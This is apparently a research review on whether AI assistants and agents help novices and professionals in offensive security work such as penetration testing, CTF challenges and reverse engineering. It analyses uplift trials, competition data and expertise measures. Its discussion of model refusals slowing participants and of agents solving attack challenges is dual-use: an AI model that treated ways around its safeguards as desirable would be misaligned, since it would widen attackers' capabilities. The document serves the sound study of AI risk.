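None of these comparisons can establish whether better strategies cause better debugging, because the researchers observed how people chose to work and didn't assign strategies to them. Teaching experiments can come closer. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) compares ways of teaching novices to locate bugs over a series of sessions. Novices taught general principles together with examples in context did significantly better than those given abstract guidelines. They improved significantly after one or two sessions, and the improvement lasted. Novices therefore seem able to learn at least some of the skills they lack in locating faults quickly, provided the teaching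 isn't too general. The study doesn't show how close they came to experts, because it compared them with novices who had received different instruction.

### Knowledge that people have but don't use

A novice may also know enough to solve a problem and still fail. David Perkins and Fay Martin studied this in the 1980s by sitting with school students as they wrote programs in Basic. When a student got stuck, the researcher first asked a general question that students could have asked themselves. If that didn't help, the researcher gave a more specific hint, and supplied the answer only if the hint failed too. A student who could continue after a general question must already have had the knowledge they needed.

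Perkins and Martin called novice programmers' knowledge "fragile". Some of what a student needs may be missing, because the student never learned it or has forgotten it. Other knowledge is inert, meaning the student has it but doesn't think to use it. For example, a student might be able to explain what a loop does and still write out the same instruction ten times. Knowledge can also be misplaced, when a student uses something learned in one setting where it doesn't belong.

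Vessey noticed something similar among professionals: novices seemed to have the same basic methods as experts but applied them less effectively. A written test of knowledge before an experiment may therefore overestimate what people can do when something goes wrong. Novices who fail to use what they know (inert knowledge) may need only a well-timed question, while those who lack the knowledge need an explanation or the answer itself.

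Perkins and colleagues described different ways beginners react to a problem. "Stoppers" stop when they can't see what to do next, and appear to give up hope of solving it themselves. "Movers" keep trying ideas and changing their code, and can use the feedback from their errors. Some of those who keep going are "tinkerers", who make changes more or less at random without working out what the program is doing, and have little more chance of success than stoppers.

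Professionals sometimes tinker too. Two in Vessey's study took what she called a "shotgun" approach, making one change after another and hoping the researcher would eventually accept one. They left the researcher to decide whether a change was right instead of justifying it themselves.

Stoppers and tinkerers may both score zero on a task, but they probably need different help. Almost any sensible suggestion could get a stopper working again. A tinkerer has plenty of things to try but no way to judge them, so another suggestion may just lead to another random change.

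More recent observations are consistent with this. In *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly recorded three students as they debugged. Comprehension, attention to evidence and a methodical approach helped the students, while a lack of sustained effort or precision hindered them. Three students are too few to show how common these patterns are.

Robins and colleagues argue that the difference between effective and ineffective novices deserves at least as much attention as the difference between novices and experts, and that strategy is a large part of what separates effective novices from ineffective ones. A group of novices with the same training may include some people who keep going and solve most problems by themselves, and others who stop at the first error message. In a small experiment, if one group has a few more of the people who keep going, researchers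 could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of what they were testing.

### How secure is the evidence?

Differences between individuals are a problem for all of this research. Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared programmers who had direct access to a computer with programmers who didn't in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. Those with direct access debugged faster, but the researchers thought the striking differences between individual programmers were perhaps the more important practical finding. Among the four experts who worked on Vessey's harder version, the slowest took almost three times as long as the fastest. In groups of four or eight, one unusual person can shift the average considerably.

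Researchers also disagree about who is an expert. According to Robins and colleagues, a novice generally takes about ten years to become an expert programmer. Yet some studies of "experts" used graduate students, who were probably only competent or proficient, so these studies may underestimate the gap between novices and real experts. When Heinonen and colleagues reviewed research on how programmers understand code, they recorded experience under six kinds of measure, including self-reports, course results, level of education, time in employment and performance on the task. Different measures may identify different people as experts. Vessey's two methods classified six of her 16 programmers differently.

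The tasks were also easier than debugging usually is. Vessey's program was straightforward, with a simple business setting and a single fault. Her participants knew there was a fault and had a correct report to compare with the faulty one, so the experiment hardly tested whether they would notice a failure themselves. They also didn't need to design a test of their repair, because the researcher told them if it was wrong. Novices might have done worse without this help. On the other hand, programmers normally run a program to see what it does, and this might have helped some participants who couldn't follow the code by reading it.

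Much of this research is four decades old, and programmers now use different languages and much better tools. Renée McCauley and colleagues, who reviewed research on learning and teaching debugging in 2008, judged that the basic problem-solving skills novices need had remained largely similar despite the changes. This seems plausible for forming and rejecting hypotheses, which depend little on the language. It is less certain for locating faults, since tools now point to many of them automatically, and the review predates AI assistants that suggest a cause and a repair in the same reply.

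Despite these weaknesses, studies of quite different groups repeatedly find that weaker programmers understand less of the program, give up wrong explanations too slowly and make changes they can't justify. Nobody has established how much each contributes, and this probably varies with the person and the task.

### Where a person gets stuck

A finishing time or a final score combines all the parts of debugging. To find out where somebody got stuck, researchers would have to observe the parts separately:

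| Part of debugging | Signs that a person is stuck there |
|---|---|
| Understanding the program | Can't explain how its sections work together |
| Noticing the failure | Carries on as if a wrong result were right |
| Forming a hypothesis | Suggests no cause, or keeps to one that the output rules out |
| Locating the fault | Can describe the problem but can't find the code responsible |
| Repairing it | Finds the right line but can't correct it, or adds a new fault |
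| Checking the repair | Can't tell whether a change has worked, or doesn't try to find out |

Studies need to observe locating and repairing separately because Katz and Anderson's students were poor at locating faults but good at repairing them. They also need to observe checking separately, because a programmer can find a fault and still be unable to confirm it, as Vessey's slowest programmer did. His finishing time alone would suggest that he had trouble finding the fault. Noticing a failure is easy to overlook as a step, because researchers remove it when they tell participants about the fault.

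Understanding is the hardest part to observe because it happens in a person's head and affects all the other parts. Asking people to think aloud gives some access to it, but may change it. In Pennington's research, programmers who talked while they worked ended up with a better understanding of what a program was for. If talking helps novices notice what they have missed, a think-aloud study could make them look more capable than they are when working in silence. Questions and hints like those of Perkins and Martin can show whether knowledge is missing or only inert, but each hint also helps the person, so it would affect any measurement of unassisted performance.

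In security exercises, error recovery can also require deciding when to give up on an approach. A faulty program normally has a repair, and Vessey's participants could be sure that theirs did. Someone attempting a capture-the-flag challenge may be following an approach that can't work, in which case they should drop it and try another. The programmers who clung to a wrong explanation of the sales report would probably find this difficult, while stoppers might abandon an approach that needed only a small correction.

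## Who counts as a novice in security work, and how can a study tell?

Unlike Vessey's programmers, people doing security work often have neither the source code nor an example of the correct output. If programming expertise still helps them, a skilled programmer who has never attacked a computer system may already have much of what an attacker needs, and calling that person a novice would be misleading.

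### How expert reverse engineers read code

Reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, is probably the security task most like ordinary program reading. Software usually reaches users as a "binary", a file of machine instructions without the programmer's comments or most of the variable and function names. A reverse engineer has to infer the purpose of those instructions.

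*Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (Brown, Mulder and Mulder, 2024) surveys research on reverse engineering binaries and finds that it has much in common with reading source code. In both, people form hypotheses, look for beacons and run code in their heads. But reverse engineers rely on a wider variety of beacons and put more effort into getting an overview. They also need knowledge that many programmers never learn, such as a processor's instruction set and how a computer loads a program.

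In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) recorded 272 hours of work by 72 reverse engineers, whom they classed as 33 experts and 39 novices. Participants had to work out what input would make each of two programs print a success message. Both programs also contained code irrelevant to the answer. The code was divided into 155 "basic blocks", short runs of instructions that the computer executes together. The screen blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could time each look at a block.

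| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never looked at (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Total looks at blocks (mean) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks looked at only once | 28% | 10% |
| Blocks dismissed in one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Typical first look at a block | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Typical longest look at a block | 6.8 s | 21.9 s |

Experts and novices spent about the same time on their first look at a block, but experts seem to have learned more from it. They could often tell that a block was irrelevant and move on, while novices kept coming back.

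The results fit the schema account quite well. Novices took 4.8 times as long as experts on a section of the second program that only checked whether the user had typed whole numbers. Mantovani and colleagues suggest that experts recognised it because they often see similar code. The blocks that slowed novices but not experts were mostly very short. Many contained uncommon instructions or required the reader to picture how the program arranged its data in memory, so novices probably struggled more from missing knowledge than from slow reading.

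The experts' route through the code seems to have mattered less. Most people in both groups started at the beginning of the program and followed its calls from one section to the next. Some novices, but no experts, worked through the sections one after another regardless of how they were connected. The researchers found no significant link between a person's route and their speed.

In earlier studies of source code, programmers typically scanned about 70 per cent of the code in the first 30 per cent of their time. Only 36 per cent of the expert reverse engineers did this, compared with 69 per cent of the novices. The blurred screen may have discouraged scanning, and the programs were small, so an overview may not have been worth the effort.

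The experts' speed is harder to interpret. They finished in 92 minutes on average and the novices in 340, but some gap was guaranteed because Mantovani and colleagues had used speed to define the groups. They asked participants how often they reverse engineered programs, took the slowest time among those who did it regularly (172 minutes), and classed everyone faster than that as an expert. A fairer comparison groups participants only by how often they said they did it. Those who chose the lowest of the four options averaged 301 minutes, and the next three groups averaged 233, 86 and 40, though the last had only three people.

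The novices were students who had already taken a course in binary analysis or reverse engineering. The researchers didn't measure how well either group could program, so the experiment shows that expert reverse engineers resemble expert programmers in some ways, but not that a good programmer would do well at reverse engineering. The closest evidence Mantovani and colleagues cite for the latter is a 2006 study by Sutherland and colleagues, which found that people with more education and technical knowledge were better at reverse engineering simple programs.

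### Expertise and the choice of technique

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 33 people attacking a whole network, appears to suggest the opposite. The 33 were among the skilled participants in a project called GAMBiT, who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. GAMBiT is part of ReSCIND, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that looks for ways to use attackers' psychology against them. A language model sorted the network's security alerts into 11 categories of technique, and the researchers tested what predicted the number of alerts in each category.

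Scores on psychological tests, including one of reflective thinking, predicted which techniques people used, but expertise, defined by whether a person was in the project's "expert" or "open" division, did not (p = 0.584). Kim and colleagues concluded that habits of thought may influence skilled practitioners' tactics more than training or experience does.

Their model doesn't really test this. In simplified form, for person *i* and technique *j*, it is:

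log(expected count) = personal baseline*ᵢ* + technique*ⱼ* + *b* × expert*ᵢ* + *cⱼ* × psychological score*ᵢ*

The weight on the psychological score, *cⱼ*, can differ by technique, but the weight on expertise, *b*, is the same for every technique. Testing *b* therefore shows only whether experts set off more alerts overall. Suppose each expert set off 40 alerts for gathering information and 10 for moving between machines, while each non-expert set off 45 and 5. The two groups would have different tactics, but *b* would be about zero because both totals are 50.

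Participants in both divisions had also passed a skills test, so the analysis included no novices. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who are at least "semi-expert".

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, ranked each participant's progress through the network from 1 to 12, and the expert division got significantly further than the open division (p = 0.042). Progress is a better guide to skill than a count of techniques, because an alert shows only that somebody tried a technique, and a beginner can try the same techniques as an expert without success.

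### Selecting 61 people from 269

The GAMBiT researchers wanted skilled participants and had to keep novices out, which is the reverse of the usual problem in an uplift study. Adding up the figures that Beltz and colleagues give for the project's three rounds shows how the pool shrank:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Completed the first screening | 269 |
| Passed it | 203 |
| Completed the skills test | 148 |
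| Passed it | 100 |
| Received a place in the schedule | 89 |
| Completed the two-day exercise | 61 |

Of the 208 people who didn't make it to the end, 114 failed one of the two screening stages. The other 94 passed everything they took but dropped out or never got a place. The final group therefore probably had more skill, and more persistence or free time, than the people who first applied.

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) compares two ways of choosing these participants, the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate and the project's own capture-the-flag skills test. The OSCP is a qualification in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Certificate holders scored higher on the test (p < 0.001) and got further in the network (p = 0.002)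 than people without the certificate.

The correlation between test scores and later progress was 0.344. Adding the test score to a prediction based on the certificate alone explained a further 5.2 per cent of the variation in progress, so the test added a little to the certificate as a way of choosing skilled people.

The test might predict progress better in a more varied group. Only people who passed it entered the network, so the correlation leaves out the weakest candidates. Height likewise predicts basketball success less well among professionals than among the general public. Most participants also never got past the second of the 12 ranks. This is close to a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds and differences in skill don't show. Two of the three rounds also included decoys designed to mislead participants, which reduced progress for reasons that had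 little to do with the test.

### Questionnaires, certificates and tests

A questionnaire is the easiest way to classify participants, but it has to ask good questions. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* asked people to rate their hacking skill from "beginner" to "expert". Such ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with, so a student may feel like an expert in one class and a beginner in another. Mantovani and colleagues asked a more concrete question, how often people did the task, and the answers tracked performance fairly well.

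Years of experience are also concrete, but they can be a poor guide to skill, as results from Vessey and from Hansen and colleagues suggest. *Battle Ground* (2023), a study of capture-the-flag players, classed anyone with up to a year of capture-the-flag experience as a beginner. All ten participants belonged to a university's capture-the-flag team, so even the beginners probably knew far more than the low-skilled attackers who concern AI developers.

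Certificates are hard to fake, but they are more useful for finding experts than novices. Somebody without one may be self-taught and very capable. The screening study recommends combining certificates with a skills test because the test can find these people. If researchers recruiting novices excluded only certificate holders, they would let in skilled people who are self-taught.

Tests measure ability more directly, though this depends on what they contain. For *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), researchers gave each candidate ten questions about subjects such as network scanning and types of attack, and required seven correct answers. Of 95 candidates, 71 passed. A quiz like this is quick, while a practical exercise also shows whether people use what they know, but takes longer and gives novices some practice before the experiment begins.

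Any of these methods can fail if people want to look less skilled than they are. Someone who wants to be paid for joining a study of novices can leave a certificate off the form or answer badly on purpose. High test scores used to be more trustworthy because it is hard to fake knowing an answer, but candidates who take a test at home may now have help from AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a competition in which the best AI team finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams, and reports that practitioners increasingly doubt whether such competitions still measure individual skill. A novice who uses AI on the entry test could look too skilled to take part.

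Researchers can also distort a sample by excluding participants after the experiment. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) reports on 22 students but analyses only 17. The researchers excluded one because very low performance suggested a lack of effort. That may have been right in a study of experienced students, but in an uplift study a novice who is stuck can look like one who isn't trying. If more people get stuck without AI, removing the worst performers would raise the control group's average more than the AI group's and make the uplift look smaller than it was.

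### What "novice" can mean

A person can be a novice at programming, security or using AI without being a novice at the others. A professional programmer may know nothing about attacking networks, and a network administrator may know a lot about security but write very little code. Either may have used AI daily for years or hardly at all.

AI literacy is skill in using AI tools, as distinct from skill in the task itself. It includes knowing what to ask, recognising a doubtful answer and combining the model with other tools. In mid-2025, one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about it. AI literacy may matter less with newer AI agents, because Sperisen and colleagues' agent needed little guidance to solve its challenges.

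Programming skill and security knowledge can affect people's results with or without AI. AI literacy mainly affects the results of people who have access to AI, so it changes the uplift. Two trials of the same model could get different results only because one recruited people who had used AI more.

Mixing different kinds of novice causes similar trouble. As a hypothetical example, suppose a trial recruits two kinds of people, all with no security training, and the true success rates are as follows:

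| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| People who can't program | 0% | 4% | 4 points |

If half the participants are programmers, the average uplift is 17 percentage points, which matches the uplift in neither group. The average rises to about 25 points if programmers make up 80 per cent of the sample and falls to about 9 if they make up 20 per cent. In all three trials, researchers could accurately describe the result as the same model's effect on "security novices".

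Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it makes the two groups similar to each other but not to the population of interest. In a small trial, it may not even make the groups very similar. Suppose 40 people take part, half of them programmers, and chance puts 12 of the programmers in the AI group and 8 in the control group. The expected success rates are then about 38 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, an apparent uplift of 26 points when the true average is 17. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens about one time in three.

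Researchers can balance programmers and non-programmers across study groups by randomising each separately, which is called stratification. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested doing the same for AI experience, screening for it, giving everyone introductory training or adjusting for it in the analysis. Training makes the participants more alike, but the results then apply to people who have had the training. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* kept AI experience separate from hacking skill in its questionnaire. It asked whether people had used AI in penetration testing as a tool, a partner or an agent, which measures their experience with AI but not how well they use it.

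### Students and professionals as stand-ins

Researchers can't recruit real attackers and randomly assign them to groups, so they study substitutes. Students are relatively easy to recruit, and many are novices. Professionals are better stand-ins for skilled attackers, but they are used to working with permission and within agreed limits. They may avoid risks a criminal would take, or be careful about things a criminal would ignore.

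Motivation is harder to match than skill. Participants in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* earned $12 for an hour's work, plus a bonus of up to $10. An attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars might keep trying for weeks. Volunteers can be persistent too. One novice in Mantovani and colleagues' unpaid study spent almost 16 hours on its two programs, but 23 of the 95 people who responded to the invitation didn't successfully complete both.

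This difference could bias an uplift estimate in either direction. If AI helps mainly by keeping discouraged people going, a trial with students would overstate the benefit to an attacker who wouldn't have given up. But a determined attacker might spend days learning to get more out of the model, or try several models, and a short trial would miss this and understate the uplift.

Asking participants about their effort can help distinguish someone who stopped after one failed attempt from someone who tried ten times and still couldn't do the task, even though they may not remember accurately. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* asked participants how many hours they had spent on each challenge and how many approaches they had tried without success.

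## What happened when novices tried offensive tasks with AI?

In a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, novices gained most from AI at the start of a task, and few people in either group completed a difficult one. Persistence as well as skill may explain this pattern, the trial's most distinctive result. The trial tested chatbots from 2025, so its results don't apply to the agents that later solved the same challenges almost unaided.

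### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use). The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, each with a series of questions. Only half the participants had access to AI.

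The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers to estimate uplift separately for novices and "technical" participants. Some technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, according to Sperisen and colleagues, but none of the tiers represented expert attackers. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out any advice themselves.

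| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points | Generally insignificant for whole chains |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Generally insignificant for whole chains |
| Speed of those who finished, with AI | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster | Insignificant |

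A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. RAND describes its estimates for completing whole chains as "generally" insignificant and doesn't single out the 18-point gain as an exception. AI may still have made a difference, because a trial can be too small to detect a real effect.

Estimates from a trial of about this size can be very uncertain. In an invented example, 15 of 40 novices finish with AI and 8 of 40 finish without it. The uplift is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to 37 points. In the same example, 22 of 40 technical participants finish with AI and 20 of 40 without it, an uplift of 5 points. Novices appear to gain 12.5 points more than technical participants, but the interval for that difference runs from about −17 to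 42 points. Showing that AI helps one group more than another takes far more participants than showing that it helps at all.

RAND presents the larger gain for novices as limited evidence. It may reflect skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Or most technical participants may have been able to finish the easiest chain without AI, leaving few people for it to help. The harder chains can't show which explanation is right, because almost nobody in either tier completed them. The speed figures are even weaker evidence, because they exclude everyone who didn't finish.

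### Onboarding and execution uplift

AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. A chatbot that explains what kind of system a novice is looking at and how to begin provides onboarding uplift, and it also provides execution uplift if it makes every later step more likely to succeed.

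If AI mainly helps people get started, the risk is that more of them will try to attack something, though most may still fail. RAND therefore advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and company security teams to prepare for more persistent ones. Help getting started could matter more outside a trial, where people have longer than eight hours.

RAND's definition combines a lack of basic knowledge with a lack of motivation, which have different implications for what would help. If novices didn't know which tool to use or how to read its output, a good introductory guide might have helped them nearly as much as a chatbot. If they lacked motivation, they may have been more like Perkins and Martin's "stoppers" and needed something that replied whenever they got stuck.

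These explanations are hard to separate even in a single case. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a newer player who met an unfamiliar kind of problem during a competition. An AI assistant identified the kind of problem and suggested an approach, though it didn't find the flag. According to the paper, the assistant kept the player engaged long enough to learn. It provided both knowledge and a reason to continue, and one player's experience can't show which usually matters more.

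The first questions may also have been easier. A 2025 chatbot might have answered easy questions almost outright but helped little with hard ones. If so, the gains came early because the models were limited, and a better model could extend them to the rest of the chain even if novices' knowledge and persistence stayed the same.

Early gains can even appear when AI helps equally at every step. Suppose that a person who reaches a question answers it with probability 0.3 without AI and 0.5 with AI, and that nobody can go on until they have answered it. As a share of everyone who started, the results would be:

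| Question | Answered without AI | Answered with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Second | 9% | 25% | 16 points |
| Third | 3% | 13% | 10 points |
| Fourth | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

This is pure execution uplift, yet it is largest on the first question because so few people reach the later ones. Researchers could count only the people who reached each question, but random assignment would then no longer make the groups comparable, because those who reached the third question without AI would probably be more capable than those who reached it with AI.

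RAND's finding is a good reason to study closely how novices begin, but it doesn't show that AI made them more persistent or taught them the basics.

### When the model refuses

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. RAND reports that the refusals made participants less efficient, which matters because they had only eight hours.

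The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is appropriate for estimating what the public could do with the same products, but the results may understate what people could do with an equally capable model that refused less.

It is harder to say how much the refusals reduced uplift. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't could be misleading, because participants who ask more questions or get further into a chain have more chances to be refused. Refusals might then correlate with success. Refusals could also have contributed to the onboarding pattern, if models helped freely with harmless early questions and refused more often as the harmful purpose became clearer.

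### A larger gain among experienced testers

A later experiment with the same time limit found a much clearer benefit. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with practical experience of penetration testing and asked them to find weaknesses in a practice network. They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, while the other could not use a language model.

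In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent found more weaknesses and scored higher when experts graded the weaknesses by severity. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. People with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses in internal systems that they couldn't reach directly from outside the network, as did only three of the 20 without it. But the highest individual score came from someone working without AI.

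This doesn't contradict RAND's result, because the experiments differed. Yu and colleagues' participants had more relevant experience, and their AI agent could carry out steps as well as suggest them. The researchers also chose a newer model, partly because safety refusals would rarely interrupt authorised testing. Their outcome measure was more sensitive too, since testers received credit for each weakness they found, whereas RAND's participants had to answer every question in a chain to complete it.

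The experiment shows that AI can be very useful to people who already know how to do the work. It included no novices, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would help them more or less than it helped these testers.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, which runs a security training platform, made a much larger comparison at its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges in nine subject areas, at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for heads of security, covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams.

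Hack The Box found that the AI teams had the greatest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times that of the human teams. The ratio was 2.40 on very easy challenges and 2.97 on hard ones. The company concluded that AI helps mid-career staff most and advised employers to give it to them first.

But a challenge of medium difficulty is not a person of medium skill, and beginners and experts could attempt the same challenges. When Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking, the advantage didn't peak in the middle:

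| Teams included | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams' |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25 per cent | 2.84 times |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.69 times |

These figures look more like skill levelling, though part of the decline was unavoidable. If human teams solve 60 per cent of the challenges, AI teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many, because that is all of them. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team. The ranking also comes from the competition itself, so it isn't an independent measure of skill. The top 5 per cent of AI teams was only six teams.

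The difficulty level at which AI teams had the largest advantage also depends on whether the advantage is measured as a ratio or in percentage points, the measure RAND used for completion. On very easy challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6 per cent and human teams 19.1 per cent, a gap of 23.5 points. On easy ones, the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 per cent, a gap of about 14 points. The ratio peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges, but if human teams did no better on those than on easy ones, the gap was roughly 17 points at most. The advantage in percentage points would then be largest on the very easy challenges.

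Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge, then averaged these ratios. This stops the most popular challenges from dominating, but it gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if 10 per cent of AI teams and 2 per cent of human teams solve one challenge, and 60 and 40 per cent solve another, the ratios are 5 and 1.5, which average 3.25. But the average solve rates are 35 per cent for AI teams and 21 per cent for human teams, a ratio of 1.67. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

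### Who was on the AI teams?

These comparisons wouldn't estimate uplift even with better arithmetic. Hack The Box didn't randomly assign teams to use AI in NeuroGrid, which it called the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. Teams entered one side of the competition or the other, so the AI teams may have been stronger to begin with.

Some of the AI entrants were developers of security agents, not novices with a new tool. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, an account by the developer whose agent came fifth, describes an AI-only contest alongside a separate one for humans. 0ca launched the agents, watched for them to stop and encouraged them to try new approaches, a role the developer calls "purely supervisory". The winning entry was also a purpose-built agent, according to its developers' paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). For teams like these, NeuroGrid compared people who build security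 agents with people who solve challenges by hand, so it didn't measure how much AI would improve the second group's performance.

Results from a later Hack The Box competition show how misleading self-selection could be. Hack The Box reports in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that 54 teams in its 2026 competition for businesses had registered AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought AI help were those who least needed it. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't prove that agents caused the better results.

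The company also sells security training, and its NeuroGrid briefing recommends that employers invest in training. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but it gives the company an interest in which comparisons to emphasise and how to interpret them, as when the briefing draws conclusions about "mid-career" staff from results on medium-difficulty challenges. The briefing gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell which differences between groups might be due to chance.

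### Does AI narrow the gap in skill?

NeuroGrid's speed results give little support to skill levelling. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster than human teams among all those that solved challenges, and about four times as fast among the top 5 per cent. Its accompanying article, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* contradicts the briefing, reporting that AI teams were marginally slower on average. In all these accounts, AI's speed advantage was greatest among the top teams. AI could therefore narrow the gap in what people can solve while widening the gap in how fast they solve it, though RAND's speed estimates, which were not statistically significant, point the other way.

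Results may also depend on skill with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examines how people used an AI assistant during a live capture-the-flag competition. Participants with little capture-the-flag expertise but a lot of AI expertise scored competitively, while those with intermediate capture-the-flag expertise who were new to AI solved few challenges.

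Nobody randomly assigned these kinds of expertise, and people who are good with AI may have other useful skills, such as programming. But if the pattern is causal, differences in AI literacy could hide skill levelling in a trial or create the appearance of it.

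## Does AI give novices the knowledge that experts have?

An AI that recognises familiar code could give novices knowledge that experts already have. In an experiment on reverse engineering, novices with AI understood programs at nearly twice their usual rate, while experts gained little. The AI was best at recognising well-known algorithms, which suggests that it supplied patterns the novices lacked. But the experiment doesn't show that the novices became as good as experts, or that they could have managed without the AI afterwards.

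### The experiment

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 self-described experts with 24 self-described novices. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts because they wanted people who had already used AI for reverse engineering. The experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two, so the novices were not complete beginners.

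Each participant analysed two programs, one that imitated a server and one that managed encrypted files. Both had 26 functions (named sections that each do a particular job) and 400 to 500 lines of code. Participants couldn't run the programs. They read them through a decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something like ordinary code but can't restore most of the original names and comments. Each participant had AI for one program, chosen at random, but not for the other.

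The AI was built into the decompiler. Participants could click on a function and ask for a summary, better names, a check for well-known algorithms, a search for security flaws or an explanation of a standard library function. They could also type questions into a chat box. The available models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

When participants felt they understood a program, they wrote an explanation of how it worked and how someone could retrieve the flag. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven checkpoints and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 points. A person's "understanding rate" was their score divided by the minutes they had spent, so 4 points in 50 minutes would be 0.08 points a minute.

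The final data covered 109 hours of work, 96 write-ups and 1,517 requests to the AI. Basque and colleagues excluded three other people, two because their write-ups were empty or irrelevant and one because they ran a program.

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The paper reports an increase of 98.55 per cent, presumably calculated from the unrounded rates. Elsewhere it gives novices' rate without AI as 0.06, but that figure probably includes sessions with AI, because the scores beside it match the averages for all sessions. The better baseline is therefore 0.04.

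Experts improved only slightly, and the change was not significant. Yet 44 of the 48 participants, including at least 20 of the 24 experts, agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. Favourable opinions are therefore weak evidence of uplift. The same caution applies to *BinXSight* (2026), which asked 27 experienced reverse engineers to rate AI-written summaries of programs.

### Did novices reach the level of experts?

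Basque and colleagues say that novices with AI reached expert levels of understanding, because their rates didn't differ significantly from those of experts, whether or not the experts used AI. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove the groups are equal. With 24 people in each group, a standard test can reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary).

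Other results in the paper suggest that a gap between novices and experts remained. When the researchers ranked participants by their understanding rate with AI, the top ten were five novices and five experts, but the bottom ten were nine novices and one expert. If the two groups had performed alike, a split at least as uneven as that in the bottom ten would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

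The novices' average of 0.07 points a minute therefore combines very different outcomes. The top ten averaged 0.17. If the five novices among them matched that figure, they contributed about half of the total behind the novices' average. AI may have been very useful to a few novices and of little use to many others.

It is also uncertain whether novices gained more than experts. The change was significant for novices and not for experts, but this doesn't mean the two changes differed significantly. Basque and colleagues report no test that compares them directly.

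The rate can also reward people for stopping early. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns 6 points in 80 minutes has a rate of only 0.075. An AI that convinces people too soon that they have finished could raise their rate without improving their understanding.

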